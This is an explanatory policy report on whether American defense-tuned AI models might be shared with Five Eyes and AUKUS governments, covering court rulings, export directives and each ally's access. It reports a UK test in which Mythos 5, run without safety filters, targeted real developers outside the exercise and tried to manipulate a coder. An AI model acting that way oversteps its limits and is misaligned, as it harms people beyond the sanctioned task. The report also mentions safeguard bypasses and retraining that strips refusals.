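# Extending defense-tuned AI models to Five Eyes and AUKUS partner governments

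## Defense-tuned models, Five Eyes and AUKUS

A defense-tuned model is a version of a commercial AI model that its developer has adapted for defense or intelligence customers, usually so that it refuses fewer of their requests. Developers train commercial models to decline certain requests, such as help with building a weapon, and the models keep this behavior wherever they run. These refusals suit the public better than they suit intelligence analysts, whose job involves reading about weapons and plots. American developers have therefore built versions for US agencies that refuse less. Whether to also provide such versions to Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the four governments with which the United States shares intelligence most closely, is a separate decision that depends on export law, intelligence agreements that predate AI by decades, and the ways a model can leak.

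### Claude Gov and its rivals

In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of Claude models "built exclusively for U.S. national security customers". According to the company, the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", understand intelligence and defense documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better. Only the first change concerns refusals. Declining to work on a document marked top secret is sensible in public use, where the document has probably been leaked, but cleared analysts read such documents routinely. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* cites a person familiar with the product as saying that the models can operate in top secret environments.

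The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a much fuller account of the differences. In it, Judge Rita Lin described three protections on the commercial Claude: training that shapes the model's behavior, live safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers agree to follow. On Claude Gov, the live safeguard records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. By January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon's platforms had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing those two limits and cannot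 see what the Pentagon does with the model.

This matters for an ally because only one of the three protections, the model's trained behavior, automatically comes with the model. The monitoring and contract terms apply only if someone writes them into the agreement and then carries them out.

The contract terms have also loosened. In 2024 Anthropic wrote exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, while its bans on weapons design, disinformation campaigns, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in force. Those exceptions covered the ordinary Claude 3 models, which US agencies reached through Amazon's government cloud. A government edition may therefore be the public model, hosted more securely and under a different contract, rather than a defense-tuned one. The difference between commercial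 and government editions affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, in 2025, when the commercial Claude it was using refused some of its prompts and Anthropic had to work with the government to resolve the problem.

Other American developers have comparable offers. OpenAI opened a government program in June 2025 that includes custom models for national security on a limited basis, and xAI followed a month later with Grok for Government. Google sells Gemini for Government, which the Pentagon chose in December 2025 as the first model on GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform. Scale AI, a data and software company, announced Defense Llama in November 2024. It is a version of Meta's Llama 3 further trained for military and intelligence work, and is available only inside US government environments. These companies have published little about how much less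 their government products refuse than their public ones, so Claude Gov remains the best-documented case.

Anthropic is no longer the Pentagon's main AI supplier. OpenAI struck a deal with the US military after the Pentagon canceled Anthropic's contract, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI workload off Anthropic and expected to move the rest within the month, according to remarks by its chief technology officer quoted in Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

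There is no known public record of any developer releasing a government-tuned variant to one of the four partners, so on public evidence, extending a defense-tuned model to an ally is a proposal without precedent. Anthropic named only US customers when it announced Claude Gov, and the deployments Lin described are American. The lack of a public record is weak evidence that no release has happened, since a release through intelligence channels would be secret.

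### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The Pentagon dropped Anthropic because the two could not agree on which uses of Claude to allow. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, they were negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil in the fall of 2025 when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let it, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind.

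On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later counted it against the government that these threats contradicted each other, since the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to it.

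Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or subvert military systems. Anthropic promised to keep supplying its models during the transition, at what it called "nominal cost," for as long as the government permitted.

Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each. On August 27 Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and noted that the government had conceded Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. On September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by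 two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at suppliers who might sabotage a product or extract data from it. Constantin reported that she thought the law's history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

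Lin and Katsas may disagree less about the technology than it seems. Even if a developer can't switch off a model it has delivered, the model's trained refusals can still stop a task at a bad moment. Defense tuning is supposed to fix that problem, and any ally that comes to depend on a model trained by someone else would also worry about such refusals.

The upheld designation stands for now. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. A June 2026 presidential memo bars vendors from disabling, degrading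 or modifying a model that American forces depend on unless the government approves first.

Neither side was arguing about foreigners, so both sides' terms leave gaps for an ally. Anthropic's surveillance limit protects only Americans. A British or Australian agency that signed the same terms would have no contractual bar on using the model to surveil its own population or the citizens of the other non-US partners. If the terms instead allowed "any lawful use", a contract with a foreign government would have to specify which country's law applies.

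A second interruption in 2026 involved Claude Mythos 5, a restricted commercial model that Anthropic made available to selected organizations because of its cyber capabilities. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* described it as the same model as Anthropic's Fable 5 with safeguards removed in some areas. It therefore resembles a defense-tuned model in what it will do, but Anthropic did not build it for government. In June, parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, lost access to it after the White House imposed limits, as DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency's red teams, which attack friendly systems to find their weak points, had been authorized to use the model under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. The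 US government also issued an export directive that month, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called unprecedented. By June 27 Anthropic had permission to restore access for select organizations, according to Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Partner governments should assume that they could also lose access to a model in the middle of their work, as the NSA did.

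### Five Eyes and AUKUS

Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of a 1946 agreement between Washington and London to share signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications. The other three countries joined the agreement over the following decade. People now use the name more loosely. When a member of the public asked the New Zealand Defence Force when it began calling military cooperation "Five Eyes", Brigadier Motley (2026), chief of staff at its headquarters, replied that the force could not identify a date. He added that the usage did not come from any new agreement and reflected a group of countries that cooperate closely on intelligence and national security. This looser usage can mislead, because membership makes sharing normal among the five but does not entitle a member to any particular American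 technology.

AUKUS is a narrower and newer pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, announced in September 2021. Its first part will provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Its second, Pillar II, covers shared advanced technology, including AI, and is the part relevant to AI models. All three AUKUS members belong to Five Eyes, but the other Five Eyes members, Canada and New Zealand, are not in AUKUS. This matters legally because of the AUKUS exemption, a 2024 change to US arms-export rules that lets approved British and Australian bodies receive many defense items without a license. Canada and New Zealand cannot use this exemption, regardless of how closely their intelligence services work with the United States.

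### Release markings and originator control

Classified documents in these partnerships carry two kinds of label. The classification, such as secret or top secret, reflects how much damage a leak would do. The release marking specifies which nationalities may see the document. NOFORN on an American document means no foreigners, including the closest allies, and AUSTEO on an Australian one means Australian eyes only. Other markings name the countries that may read the document, so a British officer with a top secret clearance may be allowed to read one American report but not another.

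Originator control is the rule that a recipient may not pass on shared material without the consent of the country that supplied it. If the United States gives Australia a report, Australia needs US consent before showing it to New Zealand or to an Australian contractor.

Both rules depend on material coming in separable pieces with a known origin, so they are hard to apply to AI models. If an analyst asks a model to summarize forty reports from three countries, each country might claim a say over the summary. Training adds to the difficulty because models can memorize parts of their training data and reproduce them later. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, envisaged prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning further trained on Defense Department material. An official can black out the sensitive paragraphs of a NOFORN report before releasing it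 to an ally, but removing sensitive material from a trained model is far harder. A variant trained on NOFORN material may therefore be unreleasable even if its capabilities raise no concerns.

### Outputs, hosted access and weights

"Giving an ally the model" can mean three quite different things, and the risk depends heavily on which.

The most modest option is to share outputs. Americans run the model and hand over what it produces, perhaps a translation or an assessment, under the usual release markings. A leak exposes those documents and whatever they reveal about American sources and interests, but it does not let the thief put new questions to the model.

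More can go wrong with hosted access, in which the ally's own staff use the model over a network while the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay with the developer or its cloud provider. Both prompts and answers can leak, and the prompts are often more revealing because they show what a service is looking for and what it does not know. Until someone notices a stolen login, an outsider can use it to access a model that refuses fewer requests. A patient intruder could also collect answers in bulk and train an imitation on them. In the reported case so far, the White House restricted Mythos 5 "partly over suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed" it. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) repeats this account, which comes from a single unnamed person quoted by Semafor. The evidence is thin, but this is the kind of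 incident to plan for.

Hosting does let someone log the traffic and cut it off, but the parties need to settle in advance who that will be. For the commercial Claude, it is Anthropic. Claude Gov runs on Amazon Web Services infrastructure, and Anthropic sees neither the prompts nor the risk scores, so the government and its contractors must spot any thief or rogue user. If a partner joined on the same terms, the developer could not help catch misuse, and the partner would be sending its secrets through machines that another country can access.

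Handing over the weights is the most far-reaching way to share a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer for as long as they have the hardware, and can train away the remaining refusals. The supplier cannot recall the weights. In the lawsuit, Lin found that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic cannot change it or turn it off. That finding helped to clear the company of holding a back door, but it also has an implication that neither party had reason to stress. A copy stolen from an ally's server would keep working even if the ally deleted its own weights and Washington cancelled the agreement.

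## What American AI the four allied governments already have

Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have had permission to use one American model family for defense work since late 2024. During 2026 at least three of them also gained access to powerful models that the public cannot use. How much a defense-tuned model would add therefore depends on the task. Partners can already apply for American models that refuse fewer requests for cybersecurity work, but no American developer has publicly offered them one for reading classified reports, planning operations or analyzing foreign intelligence.

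### Meta's exception for Llama

The earliest known exception for the Five Eyes as a group came from Meta. Anyone can download the weights of its Llama models, but Mobile World Live reported in November 2024 that the terms prohibited military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses. That month Meta made an exception for US agencies and contractors working on national security. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), by the company's president of global affairs, announced the exception and mentioned America's "closest allies" without naming any. NDTV reported that a Meta spokesperson had named Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but not Israel, as countries whose similar agencies and contractors could also use Llama.

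The exception changed the license but not the model, so a British agency that downloads Llama gets the same trained refusals as a student does. But because the agency holds the weights, it can change them. Kaplan (2025), in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, presented this as a reason to choose Llama for sensitive work, because governments can train it further on their own national security data, host it at various levels of classification, and avoid passing secrets through an outside AI provider. Further training can also remove refusals, so a partner that wants a defense-tuned model could make one without waiting for an American company to offer it, though that model would be based on Llama rather than Claude or GPT.

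The Five Eyes exception mattered to the partners because their lawyers and contractors follow licenses. A license restrains only users who intend to obey it, and Deccan Herald's article on the exception also reported that Chinese researchers had built a military AI model on Llama.

The four partners had this exception to themselves for less than a year. In September 2025 Meta extended it to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union, and Kaplan wrote that the company would consider further countries "in consultation with the US government". An official who approves a release to the Five Eyes should expect other close allies to ask for the same. Kaplan also listed the companies that would bring Llama-based products to the newly added allies, including Scale AI, but did not mention Scale's Defense Llama, so the list is not evidence that Scale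 has exported it.

### Project Glasswing's expansion

The partners' access to restricted models came mostly through cybersecurity. In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Under Project Glasswing, roughly 50 organizations received the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Britain was the only partner government among the early users. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported that Anthropic had provided the model only to the US and British governments and to about 50 mainly American companies and organizations. Australian agencies had reportedly received a briefing but no access.

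On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries were joining the project, bringing the total to about 200 organizations. Anthropic had worked on the expansion for several weeks with existing participants, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. The new participants included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organizations, and many were vendors whose code governments and other organizations depend on. Anthropic chose participants based on how much damage a breach could do. It estimated that a major attack on the code of most participants could affect more than 100 million people. Each organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. By then, the original group had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

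Anthropic did not name the countries. The list comes from the Financial Times, which cited one person familiar with the matter. Durán reports in *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* that it included all four partners and 11 other countries, among them France, Germany, India and Japan. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

A country's place on that list shows that some organization there has the model, but that organization could be a power company or a software vendor rather than the government. The Canadian and Australian governments have confirmed that they have access. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters that the federal government had joined and had access through its cyber security center, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026).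 A spokesperson for the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, told Information Age that it welcomed the expansion to the Australian government and private companies. New Zealand's government has made no comparable statement.

Like Mythos 5, Mythos Preview is a restricted general model, not a defense-tuned one. Anthropic restricted it because general release would require safeguards against misuse of its cyber abilities, and it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough. Until such safeguards exist, Anthropic has to prevent misuse by choosing who can use the model, where it would otherwise rely on refusals. A government with Mythos has passed a test of its network security and its importance to the world's software, but it has not obtained a model that will work through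 top secret reports or a contract that allows foreign intelligence analysis.

The permitted uses are narrow too. An Anthropic spokesperson described Australian access as "tightly scoped" to organizations that defend critical infrastructure or that build or run systems in core sectors, including national security, water, healthcare and finance, according to iTnews' *Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview AI program to Australia*.

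Still, cyber defense and intelligence are hard to separate in these governments. Canada's cyber security center is part of its signals intelligence agency, and the ASD is itself a signals intelligence agency. Both agencies protect their own country's networks and collect intelligence from foreign ones. If an analyst finds a flaw in widely used software, the defensive side of such an agency would want it patched, while the intelligence side could use it to get into foreign networks. Access granted for cyber security work therefore already gives a powerful model to the services that would want a defense-tuned one, and the terms of use have to keep the two purposes separate.

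### Cyber models that refuse less

Claude Gov is for US customers only, but OpenAI has come closer to offering the Five Eyes a model with loosened refusals. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that "lowers the refusal boundary for legitimate cybersecurity work". OpenAI released it to vetted users through its Trusted Access for Cyber program. Within about a week, the company was briefing Five Eyes members to vet them and sign them up, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). A source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

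By May there were three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a single task. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, and offered defensive checks instead. For a vetted user with Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit but declined to run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, built the live attack and broke into a test service.

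OpenAI produces these levels in two ways. For most vetted users, it relaxes its classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and can block them. For GPT-5.5-Cyber, it changed the model itself, which it described as "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks" and not much more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI can tighten a classifier at any time, but permissive training stays with the model. GPT-5.5-Cyber is therefore built much like a defense-tuned model, except that OpenAI tuned it for a profession rather than a government.

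Two limits make OpenAI's models for vetted users a poor substitute for a defense-tuned model in intelligence work. First, OpenAI's safeguards still block credential theft, stealth, persistence (keeping a hidden foothold in a system), malware deployment and attacks on third parties' systems. A service that spies on foreign networks does most of those things. Second, OpenAI has warned that it may restrict its permissive models where it cannot see how customers use them, for example where a customer asks it to retain no data, as an intelligence agency would. Anthropic accepts that lack of visibility with Claude Gov.

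Australia and Canada have since signed up. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had established partnerships with both, among others. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published on July 8, lists Trusted Access partnerships with both and describes a "growing and trusted partnership" with Britain on cyber, testing and evaluation. It does not mention New Zealand. The list does not distinguish governments that have relaxed classifiers from those that have the permissive model, so it shows that Australia and Canada get fewer refusals on security work, but not how many fewer.

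OpenAI published its National Security Principles the same day, and they apply to allied partnerships as well as American ones. Its contract with the Pentagon bars using its AI for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI says these restrictions are consistent with the principles, but an Australian or Canadian contract would not necessarily include them. The company had also expanded access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological work, to include selected American and allied partners in public health and biodefense. Allies may therefore get permissive access in one defensive specialty after another, long before anyone offers them a general model for intelligence work.

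Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program, which reduces safeguards for vetted security teams. As of August 21, 2026, the program covered its Opus and Sonnet models, and approved teams met fewer interruptions when working on systems they had authority to protect, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The company planned to loosen the safeguards on those models further within weeks and to add access to Mythos-class models afterward. Any security team doing legitimate work could apply. A partner government's cyber team would seem to qualify, though none has publicly said it has joined.

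In the same announcement, Anthropic explained why it was also putting Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, inside other companies' security products. It considers a model most dangerous when a user can prompt it directly and steer it toward harm. A user who receives only a patch or an alert has much less room to do that. Partner governments could get a good deal of defensive value this way without anyone having to decide whether to trust them with a permissive model. The approach suits intelligence analysis less well, because an analyst who can't ask follow-up questions loses much of the benefit.

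### Britain

Britain's science ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three are voluntary and not legally binding, and none provides for models that refuse fewer requests.

The Anthropic agreement came first, on February 13, 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) covers online public services, scientific research, startups, AI supply chain security and joint work with the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The memorandum has no defense clause. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and Anthropic said the assistant would first help people find work and training.

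DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published that July, mentions defense once. It lists "defence and security" with justice and education technology as areas in which the two sides might develop "sovereign solutions". The Ministry of Defence could use this to start talks with OpenAI, but the memorandum doesn't commit either side to a model, a network or a set of permitted uses.

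Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months, Google will "explore" a Gemini for Government offer for British departments. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform uses a product with the same name, but the memorandum places the British offer under public services and does not mention military use. It is more concrete about testing, and promises the AI Security Institute priority technical access to Google DeepMind's most advanced models. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a separate memorandum on safety and security research the same day.

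Britain has come closest to what a defense-tuned model would give it in testing. The institute published the first independent assessment of Mythos Preview, and ASD (2026) summarized the results for Australian organizations. Mythos was not dramatically better than earlier models on individual hacking tasks, but it was the first to chain those tasks into a complete intrusion without help. On some runs it finished a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that had no active defenders or alarms. When the testers divided the network into zones, the model often got stuck and needed human guidance. Its performance kept improving as the testers gave it more computing power, without reaching a plateau.

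iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that British testers also ran a cyber test of Mythos 5 without its safety filters, in which the model targeted real software developers and tried to manipulate a coder. OpenAI gave the institute GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate the model's abilities and safeguards, SecurityBrief UK reported.

These tests are useful but limited evidence for deciding on a release. They show that American developers will let a partner government's specialists use models with few or no refusals. But testers work on invented targets and don't need to type secrets into the prompt, while intelligence officers would work on real targets with real secrets, every day and in much larger numbers. The Mythos 5 test is also a warning, because a model without filters targeted people outside the exercise even while professionals were running it.

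Britain's findings also reached Australia, which did not have the model. Australia had not yet joined Glasswing when ASD published its summary on April 30, but ASD needed only the results for its guidance.

### Canada

Canada has both kinds of restricted cyber access, Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Reevely and Osman (2026) report in *Anthropic gives Canada's national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model* that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is newly authorized to use Mythos. When OpenAI announced its government cyber access program in Seoul in late May, the South Korean outlet DigitalToday reported that only the United States and Canada had joined before South Korea and Japan.

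Ottawa's other dealings with OpenAI concern oversight and infrastructure, and do not supply a model for defense. In April, Solomon said that Canada's AI Safety Institute had gained access to all of the company's "protocols", as Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) reported. The access followed a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and was meant to hold OpenAI to account. OpenAI has also offered to help Canada "stand up sovereign AI" and has considered joining the country's buildout of computing capacity, according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication.

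The Canadian government also has a domestic alternative that could weaken the case for an American model. Cohere, a Toronto developer of large language models, has said it wants a share of the country's defense spending. Reevely reported that its co-founder Ivan Zhang sat in the front row when Prime Minister Mark Carney announced an extra C$560 million for digital technology and cyber safeguards, including C$370 million for the signals intelligence agency. This interest doesn't show that Cohere has a contract, but if it did build a model for Canadian intelligence, Ottawa could decide what the model refuses to do and would not have to wait for an American release decision.

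### Australia

Australia has tied its relationship with Anthropic to investment more closely than the other partners have. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026), signed on April 1, covers safety research, the economic effects of AI, data centers, energy, startups and use by the public service. Its only reference to national security is a plan for technical exchanges about the abilities and risks of new models. Under its terms, it has no legal effect and gives Anthropic no advantage in government purchasing. Anthropic (2026) described work with Australia's AI Safety Institute as central to the agreement.

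In internal papers that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom of information law, officials told ministers that the memorandum would work like a "head agreement", under which departments could negotiate more detailed arrangements, for instance on safety or on use by public servants. These could in principle include a defense arrangement, but nothing in the briefing suggests that anyone had one in mind. The departments it lists as consulted include the prime minister's department, Finance and Home Affairs, but not Defence.

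The same briefing listed investment first among the government's aims for its meeting with Anthropic's chief executive. It noted that the United States was so far the only country where Anthropic was building its own data centers rather than buying space in other companies'. Australia was in effect bidding to become the second such country, and its selling points were land, renewable energy and political stability. The memorandum expresses hope that Australia could become a "trusted regional hub".

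On August 25, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the Business Council of Australia that the country wanted investment in frontier AI and large data centers for training it, under a single national framework run from his own department, according to MLex's *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license* (2026). But he said Australia "can be much more than a data warehouse for AI", as quoted in w.media's *Australian Government to mandate national rules for AI data centres*, and should not settle for hosting infrastructure built around foreign technology companies.

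This remains a bid, and its success would not by itself give Australia access to a defense-tuned model. A training center near Sydney could put a frontier model's weights on Australian soil without giving any Australian agency, including the intelligence services, the right to use them. Australia would still have to protect the weights, which would be a valuable target.

OpenAI's main Australian agreement is a memorandum with the data center company NEXTDC to develop a large computing campus at Eastern Creek in Sydney, as OpenAI announced. Papers released separately by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) include OpenAI's statement that the site would support "sensitive and mission-critical workloads" for government, among other customers, which leaves open which models would run there. The federal government also signed a memorandum with Microsoft on April 23 (Department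 of Industry, Science and Resources, *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft*, 2026), and the state of South Australia has its own with OpenAI (Godde, *South Australian Premier Peter Malinauskas pens deal with ChatGPT developer*). For this decision, Australia's most important access is still to Mythos and OpenAI's Trusted Access, both for cyber defense.

### New Zealand

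Of the four governments, New Zealand has the least publicly documented access to American AI. Meta's exception covers it. OpenAI began briefing Five Eyes members in April, but its July list of partnerships doesn't include New Zealand. Only an unnamed source cited by the Financial Times places the country in Project Glasswing.

On June 24, a member of the public asked New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), what it had done about the US export directive that cut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 12 (Marcus, 2026, *Mythos/Fable Revocation Response*). He requested any assessment of the loss, any correspondence with Five Eyes partners, and any earlier documents about the risk. The bureau extended its deadline to August 21 because it needed to consult others. He assumed in his questions that New Zealand had access to lose, and the bureau's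 published replies neither confirmed nor denied this.

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the GCSB, warned of "a significant increase in vulnerabilities and incidents" and briefed 300 local specialists on frontier models, according to RNZ's *New Zealand at wild frontier of AI superhacking*. It could have done both without access to Mythos. The GCSB says it is too small to collect intelligence on every threat and that Five Eyes gives it technology it could not otherwise get. The country may therefore gain the most from a shared model, but American officials would have the least past experience with New Zealand's access to draw on.

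### Access by country

The table covers publicly known access and agreements as of early December 2026. "Loosened refusals" means the developer has relaxed a model's safeguards for that government, through classifiers or training.

| Country | Developer | Kind of access | Loosened refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Meta | Llama weights, with national security use allowed | No, but the government can retrain the model itself |
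| Britain | Anthropic | Non-binding memorandum; GOV.UK assistant; Mythos Preview; Mythos 5 for testing | Yes, in a test without safety filters |
| Britain | OpenAI | Non-binding memorandum that mentions defense; cyber partnership; GPT-5.4-Cyber for testing | Yes, for testing |
| Britain | Google DeepMind | Non-binding memoranda; priority access for testers | None announced |
| Canada | Anthropic | Mythos through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | No defense tuning; restricted general model |
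| Canada | OpenAI | Trusted Access for Cyber | Yes, for cyber defense; level not public |
| Australia | Anthropic | Memorandum without legal effect; Mythos Preview for government and companies | No defense tuning; restricted general model |
| Australia | OpenAI | Trusted Access for Cyber; data center agreement with NEXTDC | Yes, for cyber defense; level not public |
| Australia | Microsoft | Memorandum on AI opportunities | None announced |
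| New Zealand | Anthropic | Mythos Preview reported for the country; government access unconfirmed | No defense tuning; restricted general model |
| New Zealand | OpenAI | Five Eyes briefings in April 2026; no partnership listed | None announced |

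## How Washington decides whether an ally gets a model

The United States has an established procedure for sharing classified military information with an ally, but none for sharing an AI model. In 2026 the Trump administration controlled access to the strongest commercial models first through a private letter from the commerce secretary and later through requests that companies were formally free to refuse. None of its known decisions concerned a defense-tuned model, but they show which offices would expect a say over one and how quickly those offices can reverse their positions.

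### The disclosure policy for classified information

The National Disclosure Policy, which rests on a presidential directive from 1971, governs the sharing of classified military information. It holds that the government should share such information only when doing so gives the United States a clear advantage. The policy sorts the information into eight categories, including weapons, applied research and military intelligence, and sets the highest classification that officials may share with each country in each category. These limits are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether New Zealand's are lower than Britain's.

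Most decisions fall to foreign disclosure officers, who work at military commands and agencies and can approve releases within the ceilings. Defense Department Directive 5230.11, issued in 1992, lists five tests for a release:

1. It fits US foreign policy toward the recipient.
2. It does not endanger US military security.
3. The recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does.
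4. The United States gets a benefit at least equal to the value of what it gives away.
5. The release contains only what its purpose requires.

A close ally will usually pass the first two, and the third depends on how well it has kept secrets before. The fifth is hard to apply to a model because nobody can reliably remove a general model's ability to write malware while keeping its ability to translate intercepts. The nearest substitutes are training a narrower model or offering hosted access and screening users' requests.

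If a release would exceed a country's ceiling, the request goes to the National Disclosure Policy Committee or to the secretary or deputy secretary of defense. The State and Defense departments, the Joint Staff and the military services have seats on the committee. Officials must also avoid giving an ally the false impression that a release is coming, so an agency that wants to offer a partner a model containing classified material needs a decision before it starts negotiating.

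All of this applies only to classified military information. Claude Gov handles classified documents, but nothing public suggests that its weights are classified. If they aren't, a disclosure officer would have to clear any classified test results or manuals that came with the model, but not the model itself. If the Pentagon had further trained a model on its own classified information, the officer would have to clear the model too.

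An unclassified model falls under export law instead. The Commerce Department licenses exports of "dual-use" technology, meaning civilian technology with military uses. The State Department has separate rules for arms exports, but it is unsettled whether they cover a model's weights. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the US government had never been known to use export controls against a particular frontier model before June 2026.

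### The directive of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few Project Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. On Friday, June 12, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned White House officials about it, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon.

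Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order in a letter requiring Anthropic to get an individual license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes that passage and adds that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

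The quoted passage makes no exception for Five Eyes nationals. US export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. That would have included a British officer on exchange at an American agency and many of the developer's staff. DW cited a New York Times report that the order could stop Anthropic employees in Canada and Britain from using the models. By contrast, the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on AI chips and model weights largely exempted 18 close allies, including all four partners, though the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

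Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

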